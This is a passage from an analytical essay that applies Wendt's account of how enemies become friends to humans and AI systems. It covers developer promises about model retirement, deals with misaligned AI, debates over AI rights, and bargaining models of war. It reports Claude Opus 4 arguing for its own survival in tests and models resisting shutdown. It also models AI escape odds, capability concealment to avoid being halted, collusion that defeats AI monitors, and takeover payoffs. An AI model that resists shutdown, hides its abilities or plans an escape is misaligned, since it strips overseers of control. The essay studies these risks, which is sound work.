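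Future intentions are the harder part of the problem. The Bahamians can rely on an American political system that changes slowly and in public, but successive versions of an AI model can differ a great deal, as the drop from 82% to 33% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows. That drop was an improvement, but Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and the company could not find a single root cause afterwards. Without knowing why one version was reckless, people can't be confident that a later one won't be, and they have to gather much of their evidence again with each release.

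## Self-restraint by humans toward AI systems

An AI system with goals of its own would be just as uncertain about people as they are about it. People could engulf it by deleting it, retraining it to have different goals, or controlling it so completely that its goals had no effect on what it did. Human self-restraint would mean choosing not to use this power, or using it only under conditions the AI system could know in advance.

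Wendt thinks that self-restraint allows others to identify with us. They first have to believe the restraint is real, and AI systems are less able to check this than people are. Developers can read a model's reasoning and rerun its decisions, but a model can't inspect its developer. It learns about people from its training text and from what it reads while running, and developers can alter both. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a model that reads a sincere promise has good reason to suspect another test. A promise that many independent people have discussed for years would be harder to fake, so public promises should be more convincing than private ones.

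### What developers have promised

Most of the published commitments come from Anthropic. The table lists four, and the last two columns are partly inferences from the company's announcements.

| Step | Cost to the company | Who can check it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights of retired models | Storage | Only Anthropic | Anthropic, a new owner or a government |
| Interviewing models when it retires them | Staff time | Outsiders, for the parts Anthropic publishes | Anthropic |
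| Keeping Claude Opus 3 available and giving it a blog | Computing capacity, and some risk of embarrassment | Paying users and readers | Anthropic |
| Letting models end abusive conversations | Some annoyed users | Users whose conversations end | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, at least for as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their preferences and record the answers, but did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic's other reasons were users' attachment to particular models,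 research on older models and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was fairly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss a retired model. Anthropic acted on both requests. Claude Opus 3 wanted somewhere to publish its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced a blog where the model would publish weekly essays for at least three months. The company would review the essays but not edit them. Paying users could also keep using the model after its retirement in January 2026. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

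Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes an earlier step. The two models could end a conversation when a user asked them to, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive user. They were not to do so if someone might be about to be harmed. The user can immediately start a new conversation or continue the old one by editing an earlier message, so ending a conversation gives the model very little protection from abuse.

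These steps are weak signals of restraint because they are cheap. A company that cared nothing for its models might also keep their weights, since researchers want them and storage costs little. Public access costs more, roughly in proportion to the number of models offered, and Anthropic has rarely provided it for retired models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company retired between its promise of November 2025 and early December 2026. Opus 3 appears to be the only one that it kept open to the public. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the first models that could end a conversation, in June and August 2026.

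A small measure can still help if it changes what an AI system stands to lose. In Salib and Goldstein's original game, a system that humans attack gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by giving in. Suppose humans promise to store the system's weights, and the hope of running again one day makes giving in worth more than 1,000. Humans still do better by attacking, but the system no longer gains by resisting. The predicted outcome changes from a fight to a peaceful shutdown, which both sides prefer. This is an inference from Salib and Goldstein's numbers, and it assumes that the system identifies with its weights and believes the promise. Even then, a system that expected humans to leave it alone would still gain by attacking them.

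*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that retiring models damages trust. Starlight reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says it partly addresses such behaviour by teaching models to see their retirement more positively. That training may be sensible, but it isn't self-restraint in Wendt's sense, because it removes the models' fear by changing the models, and being changed is close to what they had reason to fear.

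Other developers have promised less. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary from the time of the announcement, said the steps went beyond anything its author had seen at other AI labs, and no other large developer appears to have matched them since. In *AI Welfare Before Certainty*, Bartak (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's published policy on uncertainty from the practical commitments he would like to see. Guey and colleagues found that some other companies' assistants break off abusive conversations, but this behavior is not a public commitment.

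### How self-binding turned out for states

Wendt published his examples of self-binding in 1999, before the outcome of some was known. Russia later invaded Ukraine, as mentioned earlier, under a different president from the one who had promised to respect its borders. The United States and Britain had made the same promise, and Ukraine disarmed partly in return for these commitments, so its disarmament was not pure self-binding. Ukraine also gave up less than it might seem, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

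The Soviet withdrawals worked better as a signal. Western governments came to fear the Soviet Union much less, and the Cold War ended without a war between the two sides. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, largely for internal reasons, and some of its former allies joined NATO in 1999. West Germany and Japan did best. They accepted limits on their armed forces, became rich and regained the trust of the Western powers they had fought, although American forces protected them throughout.

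Wendt also mentions unilateral steps in the reconciliation between Israel and Egypt. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 without any public promise from Israel in return. Egyptian opponents of his policies assassinated him in 1981. Egypt had recovered the Sinai peninsula by 1982, and the peace has lasted.

These cases are too few and too different to establish a rule, but self-binding worked where the other side responded in kind or a third party offered protection. Ukraine could rely on neither when Russia invaded, and humans would have no outside protector against AI systems. Humans should therefore be wary of giving up anything they would need if AI systems did not restrain themselves in return.

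Wendt suggests how a party might work out what it can safely give up. A state, for example, may realise that it needs only enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, even if its rival has more. People could similarly ask how much control over AI they need. They need to be able to stop any AI system, but this does not require the freedom to delete or rewrite any system for any reason.

### Promises and deals

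Developers can keep a model's weights without asking for anything in return, whereas a deal would require something from the model. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum essay, discusses AI systems that have unwanted goals but can't yet overpower people. If people can modify or shut down such a system at will, it has reason to pretend that it shares their goals. It would have less reason to pretend if the law let it pursue its own goals openly, for example through the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

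A commenter on the essay compares this to stopping burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argues that whatever the law allows, some systems will want more and will look for secret ways to get it. The essay's author replies that most goals don't require crime. If a system is about as capable as a human and wants only paperclips, it will get more of them by making and buying them openly than by stealing and risking deactivation. The commenter still objects that AI systems don't fall ill, so one that would profit from a pandemic might start one secretly and accept some risk of getting caught. If people paid the system not to do this, it could soon demand more.

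The argument is probably right about systems that people can catch and stop. It depends mostly on that condition, which will hold less often as AI systems get better at avoiding detection. Legal freedoms might reduce the number of systems that want to deceive us, but we would still have to be able to find and stop the rest.

Since 2025, Lukas Finnveden and other AI safety researchers have also discussed narrower deals. For example, a developer might offer a system money or computing time for revealing goals the developer did not intend. The developer would learn of a serious problem, and the system would get part of what it wanted without the risk of trying to escape.

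The better the system thinks its chance of escaping is, the more it would have to trust the offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful escape is worth 100 to it, a deal the developer honours is worth 20, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The system thinks an escape would succeed with probability *p* and that the developer would keep its word with probability *c*. It prefers the deal if 20*c* is more than 100*p*, which means *c* must be more than five times *p*.

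| Chance that an escape succeeds | Trust needed to prefer the deal |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than 10% |
| 10% | More than 50% |
| 20% or more | No level of trust is enough |

Deals are therefore easiest to make while systems are weak, when developers may see little need for them. They are harder to make when the promise won't be fulfilled for years. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new owner, manager or government cancels the promise, it has a 59% chance of surviving five years and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

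A model's trust in an offer also depends on developers' other dealings with models. Developers have good reason to deceive models in tests, because a test is less informative if the model recognises it. But repeated deception gives a model less reason to believe a real offer. One proposed remedy is for a developer to reserve a particular phrase for true statements and never use it in a test. This would work only if users and hackers could not imitate the phrase.

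Even a developer that always keeps its word cannot make promises for others. Anthropic's promise to keep old weights does not bind a rival company, a thief with a copy or a government that orders their deletion. If an AI system thought of humans as one group, it might reasonably judge them by their least restrained developer. An independent trustee could hold money or copies of the weights, so that a new manager at the developer could not cancel the arrangement alone. But thieves could steal the trustee's copy, and the trustee would still have to obey the law. A treaty could bind rivals, but no such treaty exists.

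### The case against human restraint

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, thinks giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake. Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive* Bengio's warning that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. Bengio says rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down".

His concern applies even to AI systems that are not hostile to humans. Developers make mistakes, and they often have to change or stop a model to correct them. Anthropic, for example, did not learn how reckless Claude Mythos 5 was until after its release. If retraining had required the model's consent, the company would have needed permission from the system whose judgment was at fault.

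Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious, and that a system which believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He accuses Anthropic of encouraging this belief by training Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain. He also considers the company's reasoning circular, because Anthropic trains a model to express uncertainty about itself and then treats those statements as a sign that the model may have an inner life.

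The charge of circularity is largely fair. A model's answers in a retirement interview are poor evidence that it experiences anything, and Anthropic admits that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias them. Hao and Ho's experiments also give Suleyman some support on control, since a little training changed what their models resisted. But a system can have a goal that shutdown would frustrate without being conscious. If training fails to prevent such goals, people may still be safer when the system has something to gain from cooperating.

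Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, fear that granting AI systems almost any right would lead to others until humans lost power. They point out that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, which would in practice give the agent many of a corporation's rights. They want the law to require human control over AI systems. Granting only partial rights may not avoid the problem. *Debatable AI Persons* considers this option for systems whose status is disputed, and concludes that even partial rights would hinder shutdown, testing, confinement and retraining.

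AI systems may also never return our restraint, and Wendt says that self-binding is hard to keep up in that case. In the earlier calculation of how much concern would be enough, humans who cared a little about an AI system that did not care about them ended up with nothing. Copeland's point about aggressive states also applies, since a misaligned system could act like a friend until it had gained enough concessions to attack.

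### Personhood laws and public opinion

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah from 2022 to 2024. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI and any type of machine from the state's definition of a person. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and it was awaiting the state's Senate in April, as of the last action listed in PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546*. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient.

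Legislators often seem more worried about companies than about AI systems. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. The danger that companies will use AI to avoid liability is real. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI tried to get a wrongful-death suit dismissed, partly by arguing that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words. The judge did not accept this.

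The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills it examined expires or provides for a scientific review. It suggests requiring legislators to renew such a law after ten years, or to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Either rule would keep today's ban and make it easier to correct a mistake.

These laws don't stop a developer from keeping weights or interviewing models, but they make promises to AI systems less credible. A system that is not a legal person can't sue a company that breaks a promise to it, so it would have to rely on a human to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society can divide up. On this view, a state could let an AI system hold money it had earned in a deal without giving it a vote or a right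 to keep running. A blanket ban on personhood would probably rule that out.

Public opinion on AI standing depends heavily on the question asked. In a poll by the Sentience Institute, nearly four in ten American adults supported legal rights for a *sentient* AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters and found that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The institute campaigns for such oversight and asked people to choose between opposing statements, so its wording may have influenced the result. The two polls don't conflict, because someone can support both rights for a sentient system and human oversight of it.

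In a survey that The Regulatory Review cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within ten years. Support for rights that depend on sentience is therefore weak evidence of how people want to treat today's systems. As described earlier, people on average found it acceptable to shut down even a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing.

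Opposition to AI personhood also crosses party lines. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Bengio and Suleyman as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes the declaration's principle that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". If developers could follow this principle reliably, many of the moral questions about restraint would not arise. Developers would still have to deal with systems that resisted shutdown for other reasons.

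### Restraint that keeps shutdown possible

Bengio assumes in his warning that a right to exist would rule out shutdown. Alexander and Simon (2026) dispute this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which deletes it permanently. They argue that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even if some future AI systems were legal persons with a right to go on existing, because that law already balances people's rights against the safety of others. They don't think current language models qualify as persons, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would.

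*Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* compares suspending an AI system to jailing a person. A government can lock up a person who has rights if it follows a fair and open procedure. For an AI system, this could include an independent review and an appeal in which someone represents the system. Alexander and Simon add that it may be easier to switch off a cooperative system that has rights, despite the paperwork, than a hostile system that has none.

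This answers Bengio's objection about shutdown if people can suspend a system before the hearing. Otherwise, a dangerous AI system could do great harm while a court was deciding. It is less clear what happens after the suspension. If the system has a dangerous flaw and people may not retrain it without its consent, they can only keep it switched off. They could store the original and retrain a copy, but this would reassure only a system that identified with its stored weights and state. A system with a project to finish might also see little difference between indefinite suspension and deletion.

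The table applies this distinction to several forms of restraint. The assessments are inferences, and they assume that the system has not already escaped.

| Form of restraint | Could people still stop the system? | Could they withdraw the restraint later? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights of retired models | Yes | Yes, by deleting them |
| Suspending a system instead of deleting it | Yes | Yes |
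| Reviewing a suspension after it begins | Yes | Yes |
| Paying a system to reveal unwanted goals | Yes, unless the payment helps it escape | Not once it has spent the payment |
| Requiring its consent to retraining | Yes, but they might be unable to correct it | Yes, if they can still stop it |
| Requiring a court's approval before any shutdown | Only after a delay | Perhaps too late |
| Letting it run on computers it controls | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

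As long as people cannot verify what AI systems want, they have good reason to offer forms of restraint that keep a quick shutdown possible and to refuse those that don't. People lose little by storing and suspending systems, even if the systems never reciprocate. Letting a system run on its own computers could leave people in Ukraine's position, relying on the goodwill of a party they could no longer stop.

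An AI system has reason to discount any promise that people can easily withdraw. Outside checks would help, such as auditors regularly confirming that a developer still has the weights it promised to keep. A long record of keeping such promises would also help, but Anthropic's promise is only thirteen months old.

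## How the four variables act together as AI systems gain power

Growing AI power would change all four of Wendt's variables at once, and not all in the same direction. A change that strengthens one variable can weaken another, so we can't judge the prospects for friendship between humans and AI systems by counting how many variables have increased.

### How the variables interfere with one another

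A robot that can repair servers makes AI systems more like people in what they can do, but it weakens both interdependence and common fate. Having similar values weakens neither, because an AI system that shares our dislike of cruelty still needs someone to repair its cooling equipment.

The more humans and AI systems depend on each other, the more each has to fear from the other. Self-restraint reduces that fear, but Wendt points out that parties who respect each other's differences also have one more reason to stay out of each other's affairs, which makes mutual aid harder to justify.

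Dependence on AI can also leave people unable to show restraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation might keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but find the system very hard to switch off because there is no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that such dependence will reinforce itself, because once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up and lose the skills to take over again. An AI system would have little reason to see restraint in people who leave it running because they can't do without it. Fallback systems and staff who still know the work would allow people to choose whether to shut it down.

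### Why restraint has to come first

Wendt's rule doesn't specify an order for the variables, but the political scientist Charles Kupchan, who has studied how hostile states make peace, thinks the order matters a great deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' excerpt from *How Enemies Become Friends*, he argues that trade helps only after a political opening has cleared the way. ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarises his four stages: one state makes an unprompted concession, both sides take turns showing restraint, their societies grow together, and finally leaders and interest groups tell a new story about the relationship. If the same order applies to AI systems, giving them contract rights would help only after humans and AI systems had both shown some restraint.

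According to World Politics Review's *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan also thinks the grand gesture must come from the stronger side, or it will look desperate. Humans are the stronger side for now. Their promise not to delete AI systems means something because they could delete them tomorrow, and it would mean much less if AI systems already had power over them.

A party that is about to become far stronger struggles to make believable promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why, using the example of a US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that deters a party today may be trivial compared with what it could gain later, so an aggressive party can behave well and wait. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The type shift problem, which Copeland also raises, is that a party may come to want different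 things after making the promise. This suggests that both problems are severe for an AI system, because its abilities may grow quickly and its developer may retrain it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the other side is unsure what the rising party could or would do. A show of restraint then only has to make a first strike look worse than waiting, and stay believable until the situation changes, even if some doubt remains.

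Mohseni (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humans can halt AI development before the AI becomes stronger and more independent, and they do so if they expect worse terms afterwards, even when continuing could have left both sides better off. A binding promise about the later terms would avoid this loss. But the two sides have to bargain over that promise too, and the AI's bargaining position improves the longer they wait.

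Restraint by people or AI systems is visible only while they could act otherwise. Both sides can show restraint at the same time mainly when their power is roughly equal, which is also when each has most to fear from the other. People can start showing restraint earlier, but only towards AI systems that have had little chance to show that they would respond in kind.

### Who learns from whom

Karl Deutsch described power as "the ability to afford not to learn," which fits the present relationship between people and AI systems well. A developer can retrain a model if it dislikes the model's behavior, while a model that dislikes how people behave can at most complain or refuse. People can keep thinking of AI systems as property whatever the systems do, but the systems take on much of the character people give them.

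Wendt adds that what counts as power depends on what a party wants from the other. Nuclear weapons are of little use for persuading another state to become a trading partner. People might therefore keep control of the off-switch but lose influence over how both sides see the relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests one way this could begin. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen, important work will drift away from human values without anyone deciding that it should.

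A powerful party doesn't have to use its position badly. Wendt thinks that what parties use their power for matters more in the end than the power itself, and that a strong state which treats others as friends changes weak states more than they could change it. People are now the stronger party, so they have an unusual opportunity to set the roles for both themselves and AI systems. But they also have little incentive to question their own role, and if they get used to acting as owners, the habit could be hard to drop by the time AI systems are strong enough to object.

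### Three stages of power

The table applies Wendt's variables to AI systems that people can reliably control, systems about as powerful as humanity, and systems that need nothing from people. The directions in the table are inferences, and the evidence for the last two kinds of system is necessarily indirect.

| Variable | Under reliable control | Roughly equal power | No need of humans | Evidence |
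|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Rising, though AI systems depend on people far more | Highest, if people still run the machines | One-sided, with people dependent on AI | Experiments show cooperation for gain; the later stages rest on models |
| Common fate | Strong, because most disasters that hit people also stop the machines | Weaker as robots take over upkeep | Mostly gone, except for threats such as a hostile AI system | Reasoning about particular dangers, with no direct test |
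| Homogeneity | Partial in values, low in bodies | Rising in abilities, which reduces the division of labour | Uncertain, since values may drift | Surveys of models, which vary by version |
| Self-restraint by AI systems | Hard to see behind outside constraints | Visible, and most needed | People's main protection | The incidents of 2026, which were mostly discouraging |
| Self-restraint by humans | Cheap, and people can withdraw it | Risky without a response in kind | Of little importance to the AI systems | A few promises, mainly from one company |

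While people reliably control AI systems, the efficient causes are all present to some degree, so by Wendt's rule only credible restraint is missing. But close control gives a system little chance to show restraint or to develop an identity that people did not choose, so friendship is unlikely to develop far at this stage. People can still build a record of keeping their promises, which later systems could check.

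At roughly equal power, each side can help or badly hurt the other, and both have to adapt to each other. Wendt's process is most likely to work at this stage, provided the stage lasts long enough for repeated cooperation to change what each side wants. If AI progress is so rapid that the stage lasts only a few months, that will probably be too short.

Once AI systems need nothing from people, homogeneity is the only efficient cause that could remain strong, and Wendt doubts that homogeneity alone can produce friendship. Any friendship would probably have to form before then and outlast the conditions that produced it.

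Mohseni's model shows how much would depend on that survival. Suppose AI makes the resources in human hands five times as productive, so people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI system that cares nothing for people can gain from leaving them that much only if doing without them would reduce its output by more than a fifth. This threshold stays the same however capable the system becomes. If the system doesn't need people at all, it can gain from leaving them that share only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

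Without that leverage, people depend on the AI's concern for them, which Mohseni calls care and which is close to Wendt's collective identity. If an AI has all the bargaining power and human productivity stays fixed, then as the AI's capability (its output per unit of resources) rises from 5 to 50 to 500, the weight it must give to human welfare in Mohseni's formula rises from 73% to 96% to 99.6%. The upward trend holds whatever units are used, though the exact percentages change. At 99.6%, the AI would have almost no goals of its own left, which is closer to engulfment than to friendship.

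This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so it can always use more resources. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the required weight would stay at 73%. Mohseni also considers Barnett's argument that an AI system has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them, and accepts that such a system could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had. Under Wendt's rule, restraint without an efficient cause would lead to the same indifference.

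### War as a failed bargain

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) offers a rival account in which neither side's identity has to change. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war. Because fighting destroys things both sides want, rational enemies should usually prefer a deal, and the model is meant to explain why they sometimes can't reach one. He limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful side would have no need to bargain with a weaker one.

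Suppose humans and AI systems are dividing a pot worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys 20% of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any deal that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6 is in the bargaining range, meaning it leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would.

The range of acceptable deals disappears if the two sides disagree enough about their strength. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.48 from war, and a narrow range remains between 0.48 and 0.52. If each thinks its chance is 70%, each expects 0.56, and no deal can satisfy both because they would need a total of 1.12 when only 1 is available.

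Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common. Nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI systems to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be anything but a docile servant, and so see no need to bargain.

Goldstein's second cause of war is shifting power. Suppose the two sides divide a new pot of 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles both. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only 10% later. Fighting now is worth 0.72 per period to them, or 1.44 in all. If they wait, the AI systems will expect 0.72 from a later war and will concede at most 0.28 in the second period. Even if humans got the whole first pot, their total would be no more than 1.28, so they attack. Both sides would do better with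 a deal that gave humans 0.8 in each period, but the AI systems would have every reason to break it once they were stronger.

Sudden shifts in power are especially dangerous because they leave little time to adjust the terms of a bargain, and Goldstein expects AI abilities to jump. Some compromises are unusually hard to bargain over because they would themselves shift power. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off-switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves.

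A war is more likely to escalate when the two sides lack focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states limit wars by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Two states can each expect the other to spare civilians because both have civilians to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to lose, and their data centres may be inside our cities.

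### Goldstein's remedies in Wendt's terms

Goldstein would limit the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. Wendt's variables provide another reason for this, since slower growth allows more rounds of cooperation before dependence becomes one-sided. But a cap could undermine Goldstein's remedy for disagreement, which is to measure AI abilities better. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, highly capable systems hide their ability whenever hiding is easy enough and such systems are not too common. Well-meaning systems do this too, so concealment would not be evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone.

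Goldstein also wants AI systems to resemble humans, but for a different reason than Wendt. He wants the two sides to have matching things that each could agree to spare. He suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems bodies, or setting aside a territory such as Antarctica as an AI state. These measures might well help limit a war. By Wendt's reasoning, though, a self-sufficient AI state would need people less and would have a clear border to defend. The likely result is rivalry, which would still be much better than enmity.

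The two accounts are closer on political inclusion. Goldstein proposes either making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or creating a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight each other. Citizenship fits Wendt's variables better because it could give people and AI systems a group in common, although equal voting rights are unworkable because AI systems are easy to copy. Goldstein hopes that political and legal rights would lead AI systems to identify with human states instead of forming their own government. This remedy relies on a change of identity, the kind of process his model leaves out.

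Democracy may also be less essential than Wendt suggests. American Diplomacy's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2011) reports Kupchan's finding that autocratic elites have also restrained themselves towards each other and kept a lasting peace, as in the Concert of Europe.

### Where the two accounts predict different things

The table draws out predictions that neither Goldstein nor Wendt states in this form.

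| Change | Bargaining model | Wendt's account |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn exactly how strong they are | War becomes less likely | Enemies may reach a truce, but friends had little to fear anyway |
| One side becomes much stronger | It demands better terms, or the other attacks first | Friends do not exploit the change |
| Cooperation stops paying for one side | It stops cooperating | It goes on helping, at some cost, if its identity has changed |
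| One side treats the other well for years without affecting strength or payoffs | No change | Friendship becomes more likely |

Researchers could test the second row by having people and AI systems repeatedly divide a pot, with a fight as the alternative to agreement. After many rounds, they would openly change the odds of winning the fight. If the stronger side's demands rose as much as they would against a stranger, the earlier cooperation had probably not changed what that side wanted.

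Restraint also matters in models with fixed goals. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI system that can always take over but loses some reward by doing so. In one case, reward at each step counts 1% less than at the step before, and the system faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. Its expected reward is about 50 units from cooperating and 99 from taking over, before subtracting the loss, so it gains from takeover unless the loss is more than about 49. If people cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, the break-even loss is about 8 by the same formulas. If they never shut it down, it gains nothing from takeover. But this system's only goal is to keep running, and one that also had the goal of acquiring our resources would still have a reason to attack.

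Wendt suggests that models with fixed interests suit the short run and that his own suits the long run, when identities have time to change. This favours Goldstein if AI power grows within a few years, rather than over the decades that France and Germany had. AI systems can have many more interactions in a year than two governments can, but people's attitudes can't change that fast, and friendship in Wendt's sense requires both sides to change.

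### From one friendship to a whole system

Even a real friendship between one group of people and one AI system would leave most relationships as they were. Five families of leading models and 200 states, for example, would form 1,000 pairs, not counting companies or individual users. Wendt expects identification to spread from the pairs with the densest ties, partly because others imitate them. Once enough members have changed, the culture of the whole system may shift abruptly.

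AI systems could cross such a threshold much faster than states can. When a developer updates a model, its character changes in every conversation at once, as if millions of citizens had changed their minds overnight. The next update could reverse the change just as quickly.

Selection among AI systems creates another threshold. Suppose well-aligned systems leave 20% of resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 80% of what those systems have, misaligned systems lose 40% on average, more than the 20% that well-aligned systems give up. In Mohseni's model, misaligned systems then die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of it, because too few honest monitors remain. If honest monitors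 catch only 30%, the tipping point falls to about 17%. Mohseni also finds that one well-aligned system cannot protect people on its own, since the others can keep what it gives up and outgrow it.

Human groups won't all have the same influence either. If several groups can supply what an AI system needs, it can make them compete until none gets more than it would without a deal. Only a group that controls something the system can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keeps its bargaining power. Such a group could stay on good terms with AI systems long after other people had lost their influence. Those people would depend on how the group chose to treat them.

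An AI system's friendship with one group can threaten another. If a powerful AI system identified closely with the United States, China would see a rival gaining strength and might consider attacking first, as Patell and Guest fear. Kupchan, quoted in The American Prospect, says that zones of peace form around strong powers only when those powers hold back. A friendship between one state and its AI systems would be more likely to spread if both showed restraint towards other states.
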